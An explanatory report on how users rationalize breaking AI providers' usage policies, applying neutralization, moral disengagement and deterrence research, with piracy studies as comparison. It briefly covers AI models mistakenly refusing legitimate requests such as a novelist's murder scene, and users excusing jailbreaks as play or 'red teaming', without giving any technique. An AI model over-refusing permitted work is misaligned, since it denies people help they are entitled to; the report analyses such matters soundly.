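# How users rationalize violating AI usage policies and what reduces it

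## What are AI usage policies, and what counts as breaking one?

An AI usage policy is a company's set of rules for what people may do with its AI system. OpenAI has one for ChatGPT, Anthropic for Claude, Google for Gemini and xAI for Grok. These policies forbid much that nearly everyone condemns, such as fraud or making child abuse material. But they also restrict more ordinary activities, such as doing homework, writing erotic fiction, or trying to get a chatbot to misbehave to pass the time. Many people break the rules and still consider themselves decent.

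Criminologists have studied that combination for decades in other settings. One of their explanations is neutralization, a justification that lets people avoid guilt when they break a rule they accept. Someone who has never heard of the rule, or who thinks it is nonsense, has no guilt to neutralize. So it helps to know what the rules are and whom they protect before asking how people excuse breaking them.

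### Rules, refusals, filters and bans

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers everyone who submits inputs to the company's products, including people chatting in the app, programmers building on the model, and the customers who use what those programmers build. The policy is part of a contract. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), a person agrees to the terms, including the policy, by using the service, without having to read them first.

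Companies enforce their usage policies in several ways. Developers train the model to decline certain requests. Separate software, usually called a filter or classifier, can also scan a request or an answer and block it. The two look much the same to the user, and this report calls both a refusal, meaning that the AI system declines to do what the user asks. Companies can also act against a user's account. Anthropic reserves the right to warn users and to throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access. The penalties in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) also include loss of access, and users can appeal.

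Refusals and violations often don't coincide. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that "encountering a block does not by itself indicate a violation". For example, a security researcher testing her own company's server may trigger a filter even though the policy permits testing with the owner's authorization. People in her position can apply for looser safeguards through Anthropic's verification program.

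Users can also break the policy without typing anything a model would decline, for example by opening a second account after a ban or reselling access to Claude. A firm that trains its own model on thousands of Claude's harmless answers breaks it too. Neither the model nor the filter can detect these violations, because they depend on facts outside the conversation.

Even a ban doesn't reliably show what a user did. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the 11.4 million accounts the company banned in the first half of 2026 can include those of people who broke its terms of service or regional restrictions but never misused the model.

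### Whom the rules protect

OpenAI groups its rules under broad aims such as "Protect people" and "Respect privacy", while Anthropic groups its rules by type of conduct. Grouping rules by who would be harmed if they were broken is more useful for understanding why people break them.

| Who benefits | Examples from Anthropic | Examples from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Third parties | No intimate images without consent, harassment, weapons development, fraud or covert tracking | No intimate content without consent, threats, scams or misleading use of a person's likeness |
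| The user | No promotion of self-harm or eating disorders; a qualified person must review individual medical or legal advice | No promotion of self-harm or disordered eating; no real-money gambling |
| The provider | No access from unsupported regions, resale, evasion of payment or unauthorized training on outputs | No training of substitute models; no platforms reselling model access without approval |
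| The model | No sustained and needless cruelty | No such rule |

Some rules fit more than one row. The same clause covers a person who requests pro-anorexia material for herself and one who writes it for strangers. The ban on copying a model's abilities is harder to place. OpenAI presents it as a safety rule because a model trained on OpenAI's outputs may pick up the abilities without the safeguards. That concern is real, but the ban depends more on competition than on danger. It applies only to models intended as alternatives to or substitutes for OpenAI's own, so it covers a competing model with good safeguards but not an unguarded model that doesn't compete.

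Whether sexual content breaks the rules can depend on the provider. Anthropic has a general ban on sexually explicit material, including "erotic chats". OpenAI has no general ban, but it forbids non-consensual material and anything sexual involving minors. An adult writing erotica for her own amusement breaks Anthropic's policy but not OpenAI's. Anthropic's policy gives no specific reason for the rule.

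### Anthropic's rule on cruelty to its models

The rule in the last row of the table is new. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on October 8, lists "abusive behavior toward our models" among its additions, and the revised policy took effect on November 12. The clause forbids users to "engage in sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". It is the last item under a heading on cruel, abusive or psychologically harmful conduct, in the same list as bullying people and glorifying cruelty to animals.

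According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*, Anthropic limits the clause to "extreme cases" in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". Ordinary frustration, such as swearing at Claude over broken code, is exempt, as are pushback, dark creative themes, and model testing and research. Kimmins (2026), in *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot*, pointed out that Anthropic has not made clear how it will tell frustration from gratuitous cruelty.

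The main sanction is a mild one, which is that Claude can end the conversation. Anthropic gave two of its models this ability in August 2025. It said at the time that this was primarily exploratory work on AI welfare, and that it remained "highly uncertain" about the models' moral status, meaning whether they have interests that count morally. SmarterArticles' *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude* (2026) adds that the company had reported "apparent distress" in tests of Claude Opus 4 with users seeking harmful content. Such reports describe a model's output and can't establish whether it feels anything, and Anthropic doesn't claim otherwise.

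SmarterArticles suggests the rule could benefit the model, the user whose habits the cruelty might worsen, or everyone else, including the people that user later talks to. The history of the feature suggests the rule is for the model's benefit, but someone who thinks Claude feels nothing could still support it for the sake of the humans involved.

### Why the kind of rule affects its legitimacy

A user sees a rule as legitimate when he thinks the company has the right to make it and that he ought to follow it even when nobody is checking. His first argument for or against following a rule depends on whom it protects. The ban on intimate images without consent hardly needs the company's authority, since he would presumably object to such an image of himself. If a rule protects him from himself, he can say that he is an adult, and if it protects the provider, he can say that the company is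 guarding its revenue and won't miss his few dollars. With the cruelty rule, he can say that there is no victim at all.

That last reply appeared immediately. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude AI* (2026) covers a backlash and a debate over whether people owe software the treatment they owe a person. The A.V. Club ridiculed the rule in its headline, *Anthropic updates policies to outlaw "abusing" its imaginary friends*. Journalists' jokes don't show what users in general think, but they do show people rejecting a rule publicly and without embarrassment, which nobody does with the ban on child abuse material.

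Exceptions may also weaken a policy's legitimacy. OpenAI can exempt approved partners from some restrictions case by case, and Anthropic can tailor its restrictions in contracts with certain government customers. Both practices have sensible grounds, but users who learn of them may still conclude that the restrictions depend on who is asking, and that they aren't important enough to get an exception.

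If this reasoning is right, excuses should be most common when users break rules they agree with, because they need to justify doing something they consider wrong. A user who thinks regional limits are a commercial nuisance can ignore them without guilt.

### Ignorance, disagreement and excuse

Three different states of mind can lie behind the same violation.

*Ignorance* means that the person doesn't know the rule or doesn't realize that it covers the case. Honest ignorance should end when somebody explains the rule. Ignorance of AI policies is plausible, partly because they change often. OpenAI's changelog has fourteen entries since February 2021. Anthropic revises its policy every year, and admitted in October that its rules against fake accounts and fabricated news sites had been scattered across four sections.

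*Disagreement* means the person knows the rule and thinks it's wrong. She will usually say so beforehand, and say the same when a stranger breaks it. Repeating the rule achieves nothing. A better reason might persuade her, or the company might have to change the rule.

Someone making an *excuse* accepts the rule but claims to be exempt from it, whether on this occasion, in this particular case, or because of who they are. One rough test is whether they would accept the same excuse from somebody else. Another is timing, since people tend to come up with excuses when they need them.

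Ignorance, objection and excuse are hard to tell apart in practice. Someone who says "It's a stupid rule" may have believed this for years or made it up ten minutes after getting caught, and a questionnaire records both answers the same way. People also move between the three categories. A user who doesn't know the rule at first, then learns it and keeps breaking it, has to find either an objection or an excuse.

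### Four cases

A novelist might ask Claude for a gory murder scene and be refused. Anthropic forbids users to promote, trivialize or glorify graphic violence and gore, but a murder in a novel need not do any of those, so she probably hasn't broken the rules. She can explain the book and ask again without breaking them, but she may break them if she tries to defeat the safeguard. Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid jailbreaking, which means trying to make an AI system produce what its safeguards exist to prevent. Anthropic's clause refers to "harmful outputs", so she could argue that a chapter of fiction isn't one, but OpenAI's wording is just "circumventing our safeguards". A mistaken refusal can therefore lead someone who was following the rules to break them. Her complaint also doesn't fit neatly into any of the three categories, because she accepts the rule but denies that it applies to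 her scene, and she may well be right.

A user who jailbreaks a chatbot out of curiosity has broken the policy even if he deletes the result. OpenAI lists "unsolicited safety testing" as a separate prohibition, and Anthropic requires prior authorization to bypass its guardrails. He could easily not know this. He might have read that Anthropic exempts "model testing and research" and missed that the exemption applies only to the clause on cruelty. If he knows the rule but thinks outsiders should be free to probe these systems, he disagrees with it. He is making an excuse if he thinks the rule is wise for everyone else but that he was only playing around.

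A student who hands in an AI-written essay in a course that forbids it is mainly breaking the university's rule. The chatbot will probably write the essay anyway, because the request is identical to one from a student whose instructor allows it. The providers also have their own rules. OpenAI prohibits "academic dishonesty", and Anthropic prohibits submitting AI-assisted work without proper permission or attribution. Both provisions depend on what the instructor decided, so the same prompt can be a violation in a history seminar and legitimate study in a programming class. A student could plausibly be unaware of the rule if the instructor was vague, but that is much less likely if the syllabus stated it clearly.

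The last case is someone who makes a sexual image of a classmate. If he uses either company's tools, he breaks its policy, whether or not a safeguard stops him. If the classmate is under 18, the image is child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for these cases. If he uses an app whose operator has no rule against such images, he breaks no usage policy, but he has done the same thing to the classmate and quite possibly broken his school's rules and the law. It hardly matters whether he has read the clause on intimate images, because he knows she didn't agree to the image. He would also find it difficult to keep openly disagreeing with the rule, so he is most likely to use excuses to keep thinking well of himself.

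### What kind of evidence can show why people break rules, and what stops them

Researchers cannot read any of this off a chat log, and the methods they use instead differ a lot in what they can prove.

The cheapest method is to ask people what they would do. A researcher describes a situation, such as a student with a deadline and a chatbot, and asks how likely the respondent is to break the rule. These *stated intentions* are useful for studying rare or illegal acts, which are difficult or wrong to observe directly. But people misjudge themselves, and many give the answer that makes them look good. A message that lowers stated intentions may therefore have changed what people do, or only what they are willing to admit.

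A *correlation* means that two things researchers measure in the same people tend to vary together. Suppose that students who agree that "everyone does it" also report more banned AI use. The belief might lead to the cheating, but students might just as well cheat first and adopt the belief afterward to feel better, or having friends who cheat might lead to both. Measuring the belief months before the behavior helps establish which came first, but it doesn't rule out the influence of friends.

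In a *natural experiment*, an outside event such as a new law does the sorting, with no random assignment by researchers. Imagine that a college introduces a new AI rule, and reported violations fall from 40 percent of students to 25. At a similar college with no new rule, they fall from 40 to 35. The common method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the second change from the first:

(25 − 40) − (35 − 40) = −10 percentage points.

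The rule therefore cut violations by an estimated 10 points, rather than the 15 that a simple before-and-after comparison would suggest. This estimate assumes that violations at the two colleges would have changed by the same amount without the rule. It can also be wrong because of displacement, the move of a blocked activity to another place, tool or account. If students switched to a chatbot that the survey didn't ask about, the estimate would overstate the rule's effect.

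A *randomized trial* deals with the problem of comparison by letting chance decide who sees a warning. With enough people, the groups differ systematically only in the warning, so a gap in later behavior is its effect. This is the strongest design for showing cause, but it is only as good as what the researchers measure. If they end by asking participants "how likely are you to do this?", the trial has the same weakness as any study of stated intentions. Many trials are also short and use volunteers who know that someone is watching. If a warning works on paid participants during a twenty-minute session, that is weak evidence that it would work on a determined user alone at home, who can try a different chatbot.

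## How do excuses and the fear of punishment affect rule-breaking?

People who want to break a rule may hold back because they would feel guilty or because they fear punishment. In criminology, neutralization theory describes how people get rid of the guilt, and deterrence theory describes what makes the fear effective. Almost all the evidence for both theories comes from ordinary crime and delinquency, so applying them to AI users is mostly extrapolation.

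### The five techniques of neutralization

The American sociologists Sykes and Matza (1957), in *Techniques of Neutralization*, argued that juvenile delinquents seemed to believe in the rules they were breaking. This contradicted a leading explanation of the time, that delinquents belonged to a subculture with its own values, in which stealing and fighting were admirable. Many delinquents felt guilt or shame when the police caught them, though Sykes and Matza admitted that much of the evidence about guilt was clinical or impressionistic. Delinquents also often admired honest people, and might refuse to steal from friends or vandalize a church of their own faith. Their families usually told them that crime was wrong, even when the families were committing crimes themselves.

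Sykes and Matza argued that delinquents break rules they believe in by making exceptions to them. Most people think killing is wrong but accept it in war, and criminal courts recognize defenses such as insanity and self-defense. Delinquents add exceptions that no court would accept, so they still believe in the rule but think it doesn't apply to what they are about to do. Sykes and Matza sorted these exceptions into five techniques. The AI examples in the table are invented.

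| Technique | What a delinquent might say | What an AI user might say |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of responsibility | "I fell in with a bad crowd." | "I only typed a question. The chatbot wrote the insults." |
| Denial of injury | "We were just borrowing the car." | "I got past the safeguards for fun and deleted the answer." |
| Denial of the victim | "That shopkeeper is a crook." | "My landlord kept my deposit, so he deserves the fake reviews." |
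| Condemnation of the condemners | "The police are corrupt." | "They trained it on other people's books, and now they lecture me about rules." |
| Appeal to higher loyalties | "I had to help a buddy." | "My friend was about to fail, so I had it write her essay." |

Denial of the victim also has a weaker form, in which the offender has nothing against the victim but doesn't think about him. Sykes and Matza thought this was easier when the victim was absent, unknown or "a vague abstraction". The victims of a lot of AI misuse fit that description. For example, someone who resells access to a chatbot never meets the people he cheats.

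A complaint can be true and still serve as an excuse. A user who generates fake reviews of his landlord might point out that the AI company used books without permission. The company may well have done so, and he may be right to resent it, but that has no bearing on whether he should generate the reviews. Sykes and Matza described this kind of excuse, which they called condemnation of the condemners, as a change of subject, so they cared about its function rather than whether the accusation was fair.

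Researchers have since applied the theory to hacking and piracy. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* extends it to people who use AI to make sexual images of others, and notes that the theory applies when they acknowledge they may be violating social norms.

### Necessity, "everyone does it" and the ledger

Other researchers kept finding excuses that didn't fit the original list. *Classroom injustice and university students' cyberloafing*, a study of students' personal internet use in class, mentions two of the best known. One is the defense of necessity, in which a person claims to have had no acceptable alternative. An employee might paste a client's file into a banned chatbot because she sees no other way to finish by five o'clock. The other is the metaphor of the ledger, in which a person treats past good deeds as credit that offsets a bad one. A subscriber might feel that two years of paying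 on time and following the rules have earned him one night of trying to make the model misbehave.

"Everyone does it" is also a common excuse, and it is partly a factual claim. It could be checked by counting how many students in a course use AI on their essays, for example, whereas there is no similar way to check whether a landlord deserves fake reviews.

These excuses overlap a great deal. A student who says "everyone in my course uses it, so I'd have failed without it" is appealing to common practice and necessity, and arguably denying responsibility. Researchers who ask about different excuses may get different results just because their lists differ. Kaptein and van Helvoort (2018), in *A Model of Neutralization Techniques*, tried to fix this by collecting 1,251 different excuses from the academic and professional literature and sorting them into one scheme.

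They reasoned that an excuse must deny either that the act was wrong or that the person was responsible for it. People can deny that the act was wrong by distorting the facts or by negating the norm (arguing that the rule doesn't decide the matter). They can deny responsibility by blaming their circumstances or by "hiding behind oneself", for example by pleading a lack of self-control. Each of these four categories has three techniques with five subtechniques each, for a total of 60 subtechniques.

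The order of the categories matters because a person concedes more with each one. A student accused of handing in an AI-written essay might first say that nobody can really know who wrote a sentence, then that the rule is outdated, then that the deadline was impossible, and finally that he is hopeless at resisting temptation. By blaming the deadline, he more or less admits that he broke a valid rule. Kaptein and van Helvoort don't claim that people go through the excuses in this order.

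To check the scheme, the researchers asked nine academics and practitioners to classify 30 of the excuses. They chose the same subtechnique as the researchers in 85 percent of cases, which suggests that people can tell the excuses apart fairly well. But a sorting exercise can't show whether any of the excuses leads to rule-breaking.

### Moral disengagement

The psychologist Albert Bandura reached a similar theory from a different starting point. *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (Bandura, 1999) starts from the premise that people adopt moral standards as they grow up and condemn themselves when they fall short. The prospect of self-condemnation restrains them in advance, but only if something activates it. Bandura uses the term "moral disengagement" for the ways in which people keep it inactive.

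He described four points at which this can happen. People can redefine the act by finding a moral purpose for it, giving it a nicer name or comparing it with something worse. They can obscure their part in it by passing responsibility to an authority or spreading it across a group. They can play down or ignore the consequences. They can also blame the victim or stop seeing the victim as fully human.

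Sykes and Matza described much of this under other names, but Bandura gave more attention to language. He cited an experiment in which people behaved more cruelly when the researchers used sanitized words for acts of aggression. Similarly, someone who breaks an AI system's rules only for amusement can make it sound respectable by calling it "red teaming," the industry's term for attacking a system to find its faults, usually with permission.

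Bandura thought that redefining the act was the most powerful kind of moral disengagement, because it can replace guilt with pride. A jailbreaker who believes he is exposing a dangerous product may feel that he is doing the public a favor. A provider that appeals to his conscience will then be appealing to someone who already thinks he is doing the right thing.

Authority can have a similar effect. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, which Bandura discussed, people were more willing to hurt a stranger when a legitimate authority gave the order and was close by. Chatbots don't give orders, but a user could easily treat a model's compliance as permission, assuming it would have refused if anything were wrong. That assumption would often be mistaken, since models answer many requests that break the rules.

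Bandura wrote mainly about war, terrorism and genocide, but psychologists have also applied his theory to much milder conduct, including the ordinary misbehavior of schoolchildren. This suggests it may also apply to a student with a late essay.

### Do excuses come before the act or after it?

Sykes and Matza's theory depends on excuses coming before a violation and making it possible, though they accepted that people also make excuses afterward. The timing matters for reducing violations, because if people only make excuses after breaking a rule, arguing them out of those excuses will make them feel worse about what they did without having prevented it.

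Researchers have struggled to settle whether people make excuses before they break a rule or only afterward. According to Kaptein and van Helvoort, a 2005 review of the theory by Maruna and Copes identified this distinction as the theory's most significant problem. Kaptein and van Helvoort's own scheme avoids it by treating the two kinds of excuse as the same. A survey that asks people only once about their excuses and offenses can't show which came first, so later researchers followed the same young people over several years. They got conflicting results.

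*Rationalizing Delinquency* (Rebellon, Manasse and colleagues, 2014) used data on 626 young people in New Hampshire. It found that attitudes and behavior had some influence on each other, but behavior changed attitudes much more than the reverse. The study measured attitudes toward delinquency in general, which aren't quite the same as excuses, since a teenager who thinks shoplifting is fine doesn't need an excuse for it.

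Topalli, Higgins and Copes (2014) reached the opposite result in *Causal Model of Neutralization Acceptance and Delinquency*. Copes also co-wrote the 2005 review. Using data from an American program to keep children out of gangs, they concluded that accepting excuses had a causal effect on delinquency. They also found that the children fell into four groups that remained stable from age 12 to 16, and that those who made excuses most readily were also the most delinquent. The stable groups also fit poorly with the original theory, because they suggest that some people are more inclined to make excuses than others, whereas Sykes and Matza described excuses as something people use to get past a particular rule on a particular occasion.

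None of these researchers assigned anyone to believe an excuse, so "causal" here means that a statistical model fitted the data better when the effect ran in one direction. The surveys were also much too far apart to show whether the excuse or the offence came first. Whether a boy thought of an excuse ten minutes before stealing a bicycle or ten minutes after, his answers the following spring would look the same.

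Other long-term studies have the same difficulty. Decrop and McCart (2026), in *It's Okay, Everyone Else Is Doing It*, followed 1,354 young Americans who had been in trouble with the law, surveying them 11 times over seven years. The participants' moral disengagement and their friends' delinquency declined together. Their friends' better behavior might have left them with fewer excuses, they might have chosen better-behaved friends once they stopped making excuses, or they might all have matured.

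Both sides are probably partly right. Someone may break a rule on impulse, invent an excuse afterward, and then have the excuse ready the next time. In *Disengaging from Evil*, Sijtsema, Garofalo and colleagues (2019) similarly expected moral disengagement and antisocial behavior in teenagers to influence each other, and thought that habitually justifying the behavior might make it more likely to happen again. If so, challenging excuses should do more to prevent repeat violations than first ones. But while the long-term studies disagree, challenging excuses alone can't be counted on to have a large effect.

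### People who never accepted the rule

Sykes and Matza conceded that some delinquents might be so cut off from conventional society that they had nothing to neutralize. They also mentioned people who break the law out of conviction, such as conscientious objectors in the two world wars. Such people tend to feel like martyrs when the authorities punish them, and they feel indignation rather than the shame a delinquent would feel.

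A user's reaction to being banned is another rough way to tell disagreement from excuse. A user who believes that everyone should have unrestricted access to AI would presumably be angry about a ban and happy to explain why in public. Someone who had been making excuses would be more embarrassed. The test isn't reliable, though. Sykes and Matza noticed that ordinary delinquents could be indignant too, often because other people had got away with the same thing.

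Psychologists have had a similar argument about psychopathy, a personality type marked by impulsiveness and low empathy, and the evidence hasn't settled it. Sijtsema and colleagues explain that some researchers expect people with psychopathic traits to make more excuses for bad behavior, while others expect them to make fewer because they don't see the behavior as wrong and so have no guilt to relieve.

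Questionnaires can't distinguish excuses from sincere objections, so a researcher who counts every statement like "using AI on an essay doesn't hurt anyone" as an excuse will wrongly include people who just disagree with the rule.

### Certainty, severity and speed of punishment

Deterrence can work on people who feel no guilt. The theory dates from the eighteenth century, when Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham argued that punishment prevents crime best when it is certain, severe and swift. For an AI user, certainty is the chance that the provider notices a violation and acts on it. Severity is how much the penalty hurts, and swiftness, which criminologists call celerity, is how soon it arrives. People can only respond to the risk they perceive, which may be far from the real one.

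Reviewers generally agree that the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity. The criminologist Daniel Nagin went further in his review of the research, concluding that the certainty of being caught, specifically, is the deterrent (Nagin, in *Deterrence*). Penalties in Florida rise sharply when offenders turn 18 and move to the adult courts, yet one careful study found hardly any drop in offending at that age. By contrast, roughly doubling police patrols at high-crime locations reduced calls about crime by 6 to 13 percent in a randomized experiment.

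Nagin also described how robbery rose sharply in Denmark after the German occupiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944. Fraud was less affected, because controlling it never depended much on police patrols. Misusing a chatbot at home is more like fraud in this respect. Users don't see anyone patrolling, so a provider could become much better at detecting violations without users noticing.

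The certainty of being caught may matter so much partly because other people find out. Someone who is arrested can lose his job or his family's respect, whatever the sentence. A student whose university catches him using AI faces similar consequences, but a person who loses a chatbot account that nobody else knew about does not.

A punishment can deter people without being harsh, but it still has to be unpleasant. Nagin discussed a trial in which courts tried different ways of getting people to pay overdue fines, and the imminent threat of even a short time in jail worked very well. He concluded that certainty only deters when it leads to a "distasteful consequence".

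Researchers agree less about the speed of punishment. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, ranks it behind certainty and ahead of severity, while Nagin thinks its effect is ambiguous even in theory, since some people would rather get a punishment over with. The best direct test is Dušek and Traxler's (2024) *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment*, which studied speed-camera tickets in a Czech town near Prague. They had the town's software randomize the order in which officials processed tickets, so that some went out within four days and others typically took two to four weeks. They also used an earlier backlog that had delayed tickets by up to three months.

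Getting a ticket made drivers 34 to 44 percent less likely to speed, and the study found no reliable difference in this effect between tickets sent sooner and later. The result was surprising because 48 percent of crime scholars surveyed for it had said that the speed of punishment plays a major role in deterrence. Many of them also said they knew of little or no evidence. However, drivers whose tickets went out four or more weeks late were 7 to 9 percent less likely to pay on time, perhaps because they concluded that the authority was disorganized.

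The Czech result applies to people who have already been punished, and it compares delays of days with delays of weeks. It is weak evidence about a chatbot that blocks a request within a second. Some early psychological studies did find that timing mattered at that scale, but they were about disciplining small children.

Deterrence also depends on the type of offense. In *Classical deterrence theory revisited*, Abramovaite, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues modeled the effects of detection rates, sentence length and the speed of proceedings together, using records from 41 police areas in England and Wales between 1994 and 2008. Higher detection rates reduced both burglary and theft. Longer sentences reduced only burglary, and faster proceedings reduced only theft. None of the three reduced violence. Tyler likewise reports that deterrence works on crimes people commit for money, such as burglary,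 but not on expressive crimes or those committed in the heat of the moment. If the same holds for AI misuse, the threat of a ban should do more to stop someone reselling accounts than someone abusing a chatbot out of boredom.

Even where deterrence works, its effects are usually modest. Tyler cites a study in which differences in perceived risk explained about 5 percent of the variation in drug use. He also cites an estimate that the perceived chance of punishment has little or no effect until it reaches about 30 percent. Publicity can raise perceived risk for a while. When the authorities publicized a crackdown on drunk driving, offenses fell, then returned to their old level once drivers realized that the real risk was still low.

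There is reason for some caution about all these numbers. *Is Deterrence Effective?* (Dolling, Entorf and colleagues, 2009) analyzed 700 studies of deterrence and found that the results depended partly on the research methods. In *Getting Deterrence Right*, Mears and Stafford (2025) complain that most researchers study the certainty of punishment by itself, when every real punishment also has some severity and speed. They think it is still unclear under what conditions legal punishment deters crime at all.

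### A worked example with guilt and punishment

Guilt and punishment can go into a single calculation. It borrows from the economist Gary Becker, who in 1968 modeled crime as a choice that people make when they expect to gain more from breaking the law than from obeying it. Becker's basic model has no term for guilt. Adding one, in the spirit of Bandura's self-condemnation, gives a simple rule. A person breaks the rule if

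benefit > (chance of detection × loss) + guilt.

Suppose a user would get a benefit of 5 from breaking a rule. He thinks there is a 2 percent chance that the provider will detect it, and the harm to him from losing his account would be 20. He accepts the rule, and his guilt would be 6. These numbers are invented, and the benefit, harm and guilt are all in the same arbitrary unit.

| Situation | Expected punishment | Guilt | Total cost | Does he act? |
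|---|---|---|---|---|
| He has no excuse | 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 | 6 | 6.4 | No |
| An excuse halves his guilt | 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 | 3 | 3.4 | Yes |
| He has the excuse and can easily open a new account | 0.02 × 2 = 0.04 | 3 | 3.04 | Yes |
| He never accepted the rule | 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | Yes |

At first, guilt accounts for nearly all of what deters the user. The threat of a ban contributes only 0.4 of the 6.4, so the provider might believe its enforcement is keeping him honest when it is mostly his conscience. Once he finds an excuse, the provider would need an expected punishment of more than 2 to stop him. With a loss of 20, the chance of detection would have to be above 10 percent, five times the original chance. For a user who never accepted the rule, the chance would have to be above 25 percent.

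New accounts are an even bigger problem. If the user can replace a banned account in a few minutes, he loses only 2, and the expected punishment falls to 0.04. Even if the provider detected every violation, his total loss would be 2 + 3 = 5, which only equals the benefit. This illustrates Nagin's point about distasteful consequences, since better detection achieves very little when the user doesn't mind what follows.

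Research on crime suggests that making punishment more likely deters people more than making it harsher, but the formula treats the two as interchangeable. It gives the same result whether the loss rises from 20 to 100 or the chance of detection rises from 2 to 10 percent. If perceived risks below about 30 percent have little effect, even a 10 percent chance wouldn't be enough. The formula also leaves out how quickly punishment arrives, which Abramovaite and colleagues account for by shrinking the loss as the delay grows.

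The formula also leaves out any effect of punishment on guilt. *A Fine is a Price*, a well-known paper that Tyler discusses, argues that penalizing an act can weaken people's moral reasons for avoiding it. Suppose the provider raises the chance of detection to 5 percent, which brings the expected punishment up to 1. If the user now sees a ban as the price of misbehaving, and his guilt falls from 6 to 3.5, his guilt and expected punishment add up to 4.5, and he breaks a rule he followed before the crackdown.

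Tyler thinks authorities may be able to avoid this by enforcing rules fairly, which includes explaining their decisions and letting people state their case. In one study, police officers trained to do this patrolled high-crime areas intensively, and crime fell while the public's view of the police improved. More generally, he argues that believing an authority has the right to make rules influences people more than the risk of punishment does. A provider that bans people by mistake and ignores their appeals would weaken that belief and give them a good excuse for breaking the rules later.

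## What did research on digital piracy find about excuses and enforcement?

Digital piracy is the copying or sharing of music, films, software and games without the copyright holder's permission. Like much AI misuse, it takes little effort and is done alone at a computer, often by people who would never commit an ordinary theft. Researchers have studied piracy for much longer than AI misuse. In *Nature or Nurture*, Lowry, Zhang and Wu (2016) gathered 257 studies of why people pirate. Economists have also measured the effects of record companies' lawsuits against file sharers and of new anti-piracy laws in Sweden and France.

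### What file sharers said

Moore and McMullan (2009), in *Neutralizations and Rationalizations of Digital Piracy*, interviewed 44 students at three universities in the American South who admitted to sharing files, mostly music. All 44 knew it was illegal, and 38 did it almost every day. Yet 42 said they would never steal a CD or a film from a shop. This pattern seems to fit neutralization theory.

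The researchers asked the students why they had carried on after learning that file sharing was illegal. Twenty-five of them (57 percent) said their main reason was that it did no harm. Some argued that it helped musicians, because listeners would later buy the album or a concert ticket. Only one of the students who made this argument was buying more CDs than before, and several students couldn't remember when they had last bought a CD or DVD in a shop. The students thought mainly about performers and hardly at all about songwriters or studio staff.

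Seven students (16 percent) said that there was no victim, for example because the artist had dropped out of the charts and wasn't selling anything anyway. This is close to saying that there was no harm. Another seven said that everyone else was doing it. About half of them thought file sharing was more acceptable because their friends did it, and the rest thought the record companies were unlikely to pick them out of such a large crowd. One student reasoned that the industry would go after someone sharing 2,000 songs before it bothered with his 20. Students who reasoned this way were estimating risk, which has nothing to do with guilt, but a questionnaire would record the same excuse for both groups.

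Moore and McMullan had no comparison group of non-pirates, so they couldn't tell whether pirates believed these excuses more than other people did. Anyone asked to explain an illegal habit will also come up with some reason for it. The students were volunteers from criminology and criminal justice courses, and may have come across neutralization theory in class. The interviews are good evidence of the excuses pirates give, but not that the excuses led to any piracy.

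### Which excuses go with piracy

An early survey, which Hinduja published in 2007, found that students' acceptance of excuses was only weakly related to their piracy, according to *Crime Specific Neutralizations* (Smallridge and Roberts, 2013). Hinduja collected the answers before the record industry began suing file sharers, when students had less reason to think about the rules.

Morris and Higgins (2009), in *Neutralizing Potential and Self-Reported Digital Piracy*, asked 585 American undergraduates what they had pirated and what they would be willing to pirate in a hypothetical situation. Students who accepted more excuses had pirated more music, video and software, though the link was clearer for music and video. Friends' behavior seemed to matter most, and students may get both excuses and files from their friends. After accounting for other explanations, Morris and Higgins found what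 they called "modest" support for neutralization theory.

Siponen, Vance and Willison (2012), in *New insights into the problem of software piracy*, tested seven excuses separately in a survey of 183 graduate students at a European business school. Only two predicted an intention to pirate software: the appeal to higher loyalties, such as copying a program for a friend who can't afford it, and condemnation of the condemners, such as complaining that software agreements are unfair. Denial of injury, the most common excuse in Moore and McMullan's interviews, did not predict it. The two results are compatible, because if nearly everyone thinks copying is harmless, including people who never do it, that belief won't distinguish pirates from anyone else.

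In the broadest study, Smallridge and Roberts asked 304 students at two American universities how far they agreed with each of 22 excuses. The students then read four short scenarios and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to pirate music, a film, software or a game. Two of the excuses were new. One, which the researchers called "DRM defiance", was pirating something to protest against or get around digital rights management, the software that restricts how buyers can use a file. The other was a promise to buy the product later.

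The table gives the statistically significant standardized coefficients. A coefficient of 0.30 means that students who scored one standard deviation higher on an excuse were 0.30 standard deviations more willing to pirate, holding the other excuses and some personal characteristics constant.

| Excuse | Music | Films | Software | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Everyone does it" | 0.30 | 0.30 | – | – |
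| Necessity | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.46 | – |
| Appeal to higher loyalties | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.26 | – |
| Defiance of copy protection | – | 0.20 | – | 0.33 |
| Denial of responsibility | −0.14 | −0.17 | – | – |
| Ledger of good deeds (one of two statements) | −0.15 | – | – | – |
| "I'll buy it later" (one of two statements) | – | – | – | −0.14 |

For music, the coefficient for "everyone does it" works out at about 10 points on the 100-point scale, and for software, the coefficient for necessity is about 17 points. Smallridge and Roberts weren't surprised by the software result, because college courses often require expensive programs. Some of the students who pleaded necessity may therefore have really needed the software.

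The negative coefficients are a problem for the theory because they mean that students who accepted the excuse were *less* willing to pirate. Smallridge and Roberts suggest that not every excuse suits every offense. The metaphor of the ledger, for example, came from interviews with a professional dealer in stolen goods, whose crimes were more serious than pirating a few songs. The negative coefficients may also have a statistical cause. People who accept one excuse tend to accept others, so each coefficient measures only the part of an excuse that it doesn't share with the rest, and estimates of that part are often erratic. When Smallridge and Roberts combined all the excuses into one score, students with higher scores were more willing to commit all four kinds of piracy.

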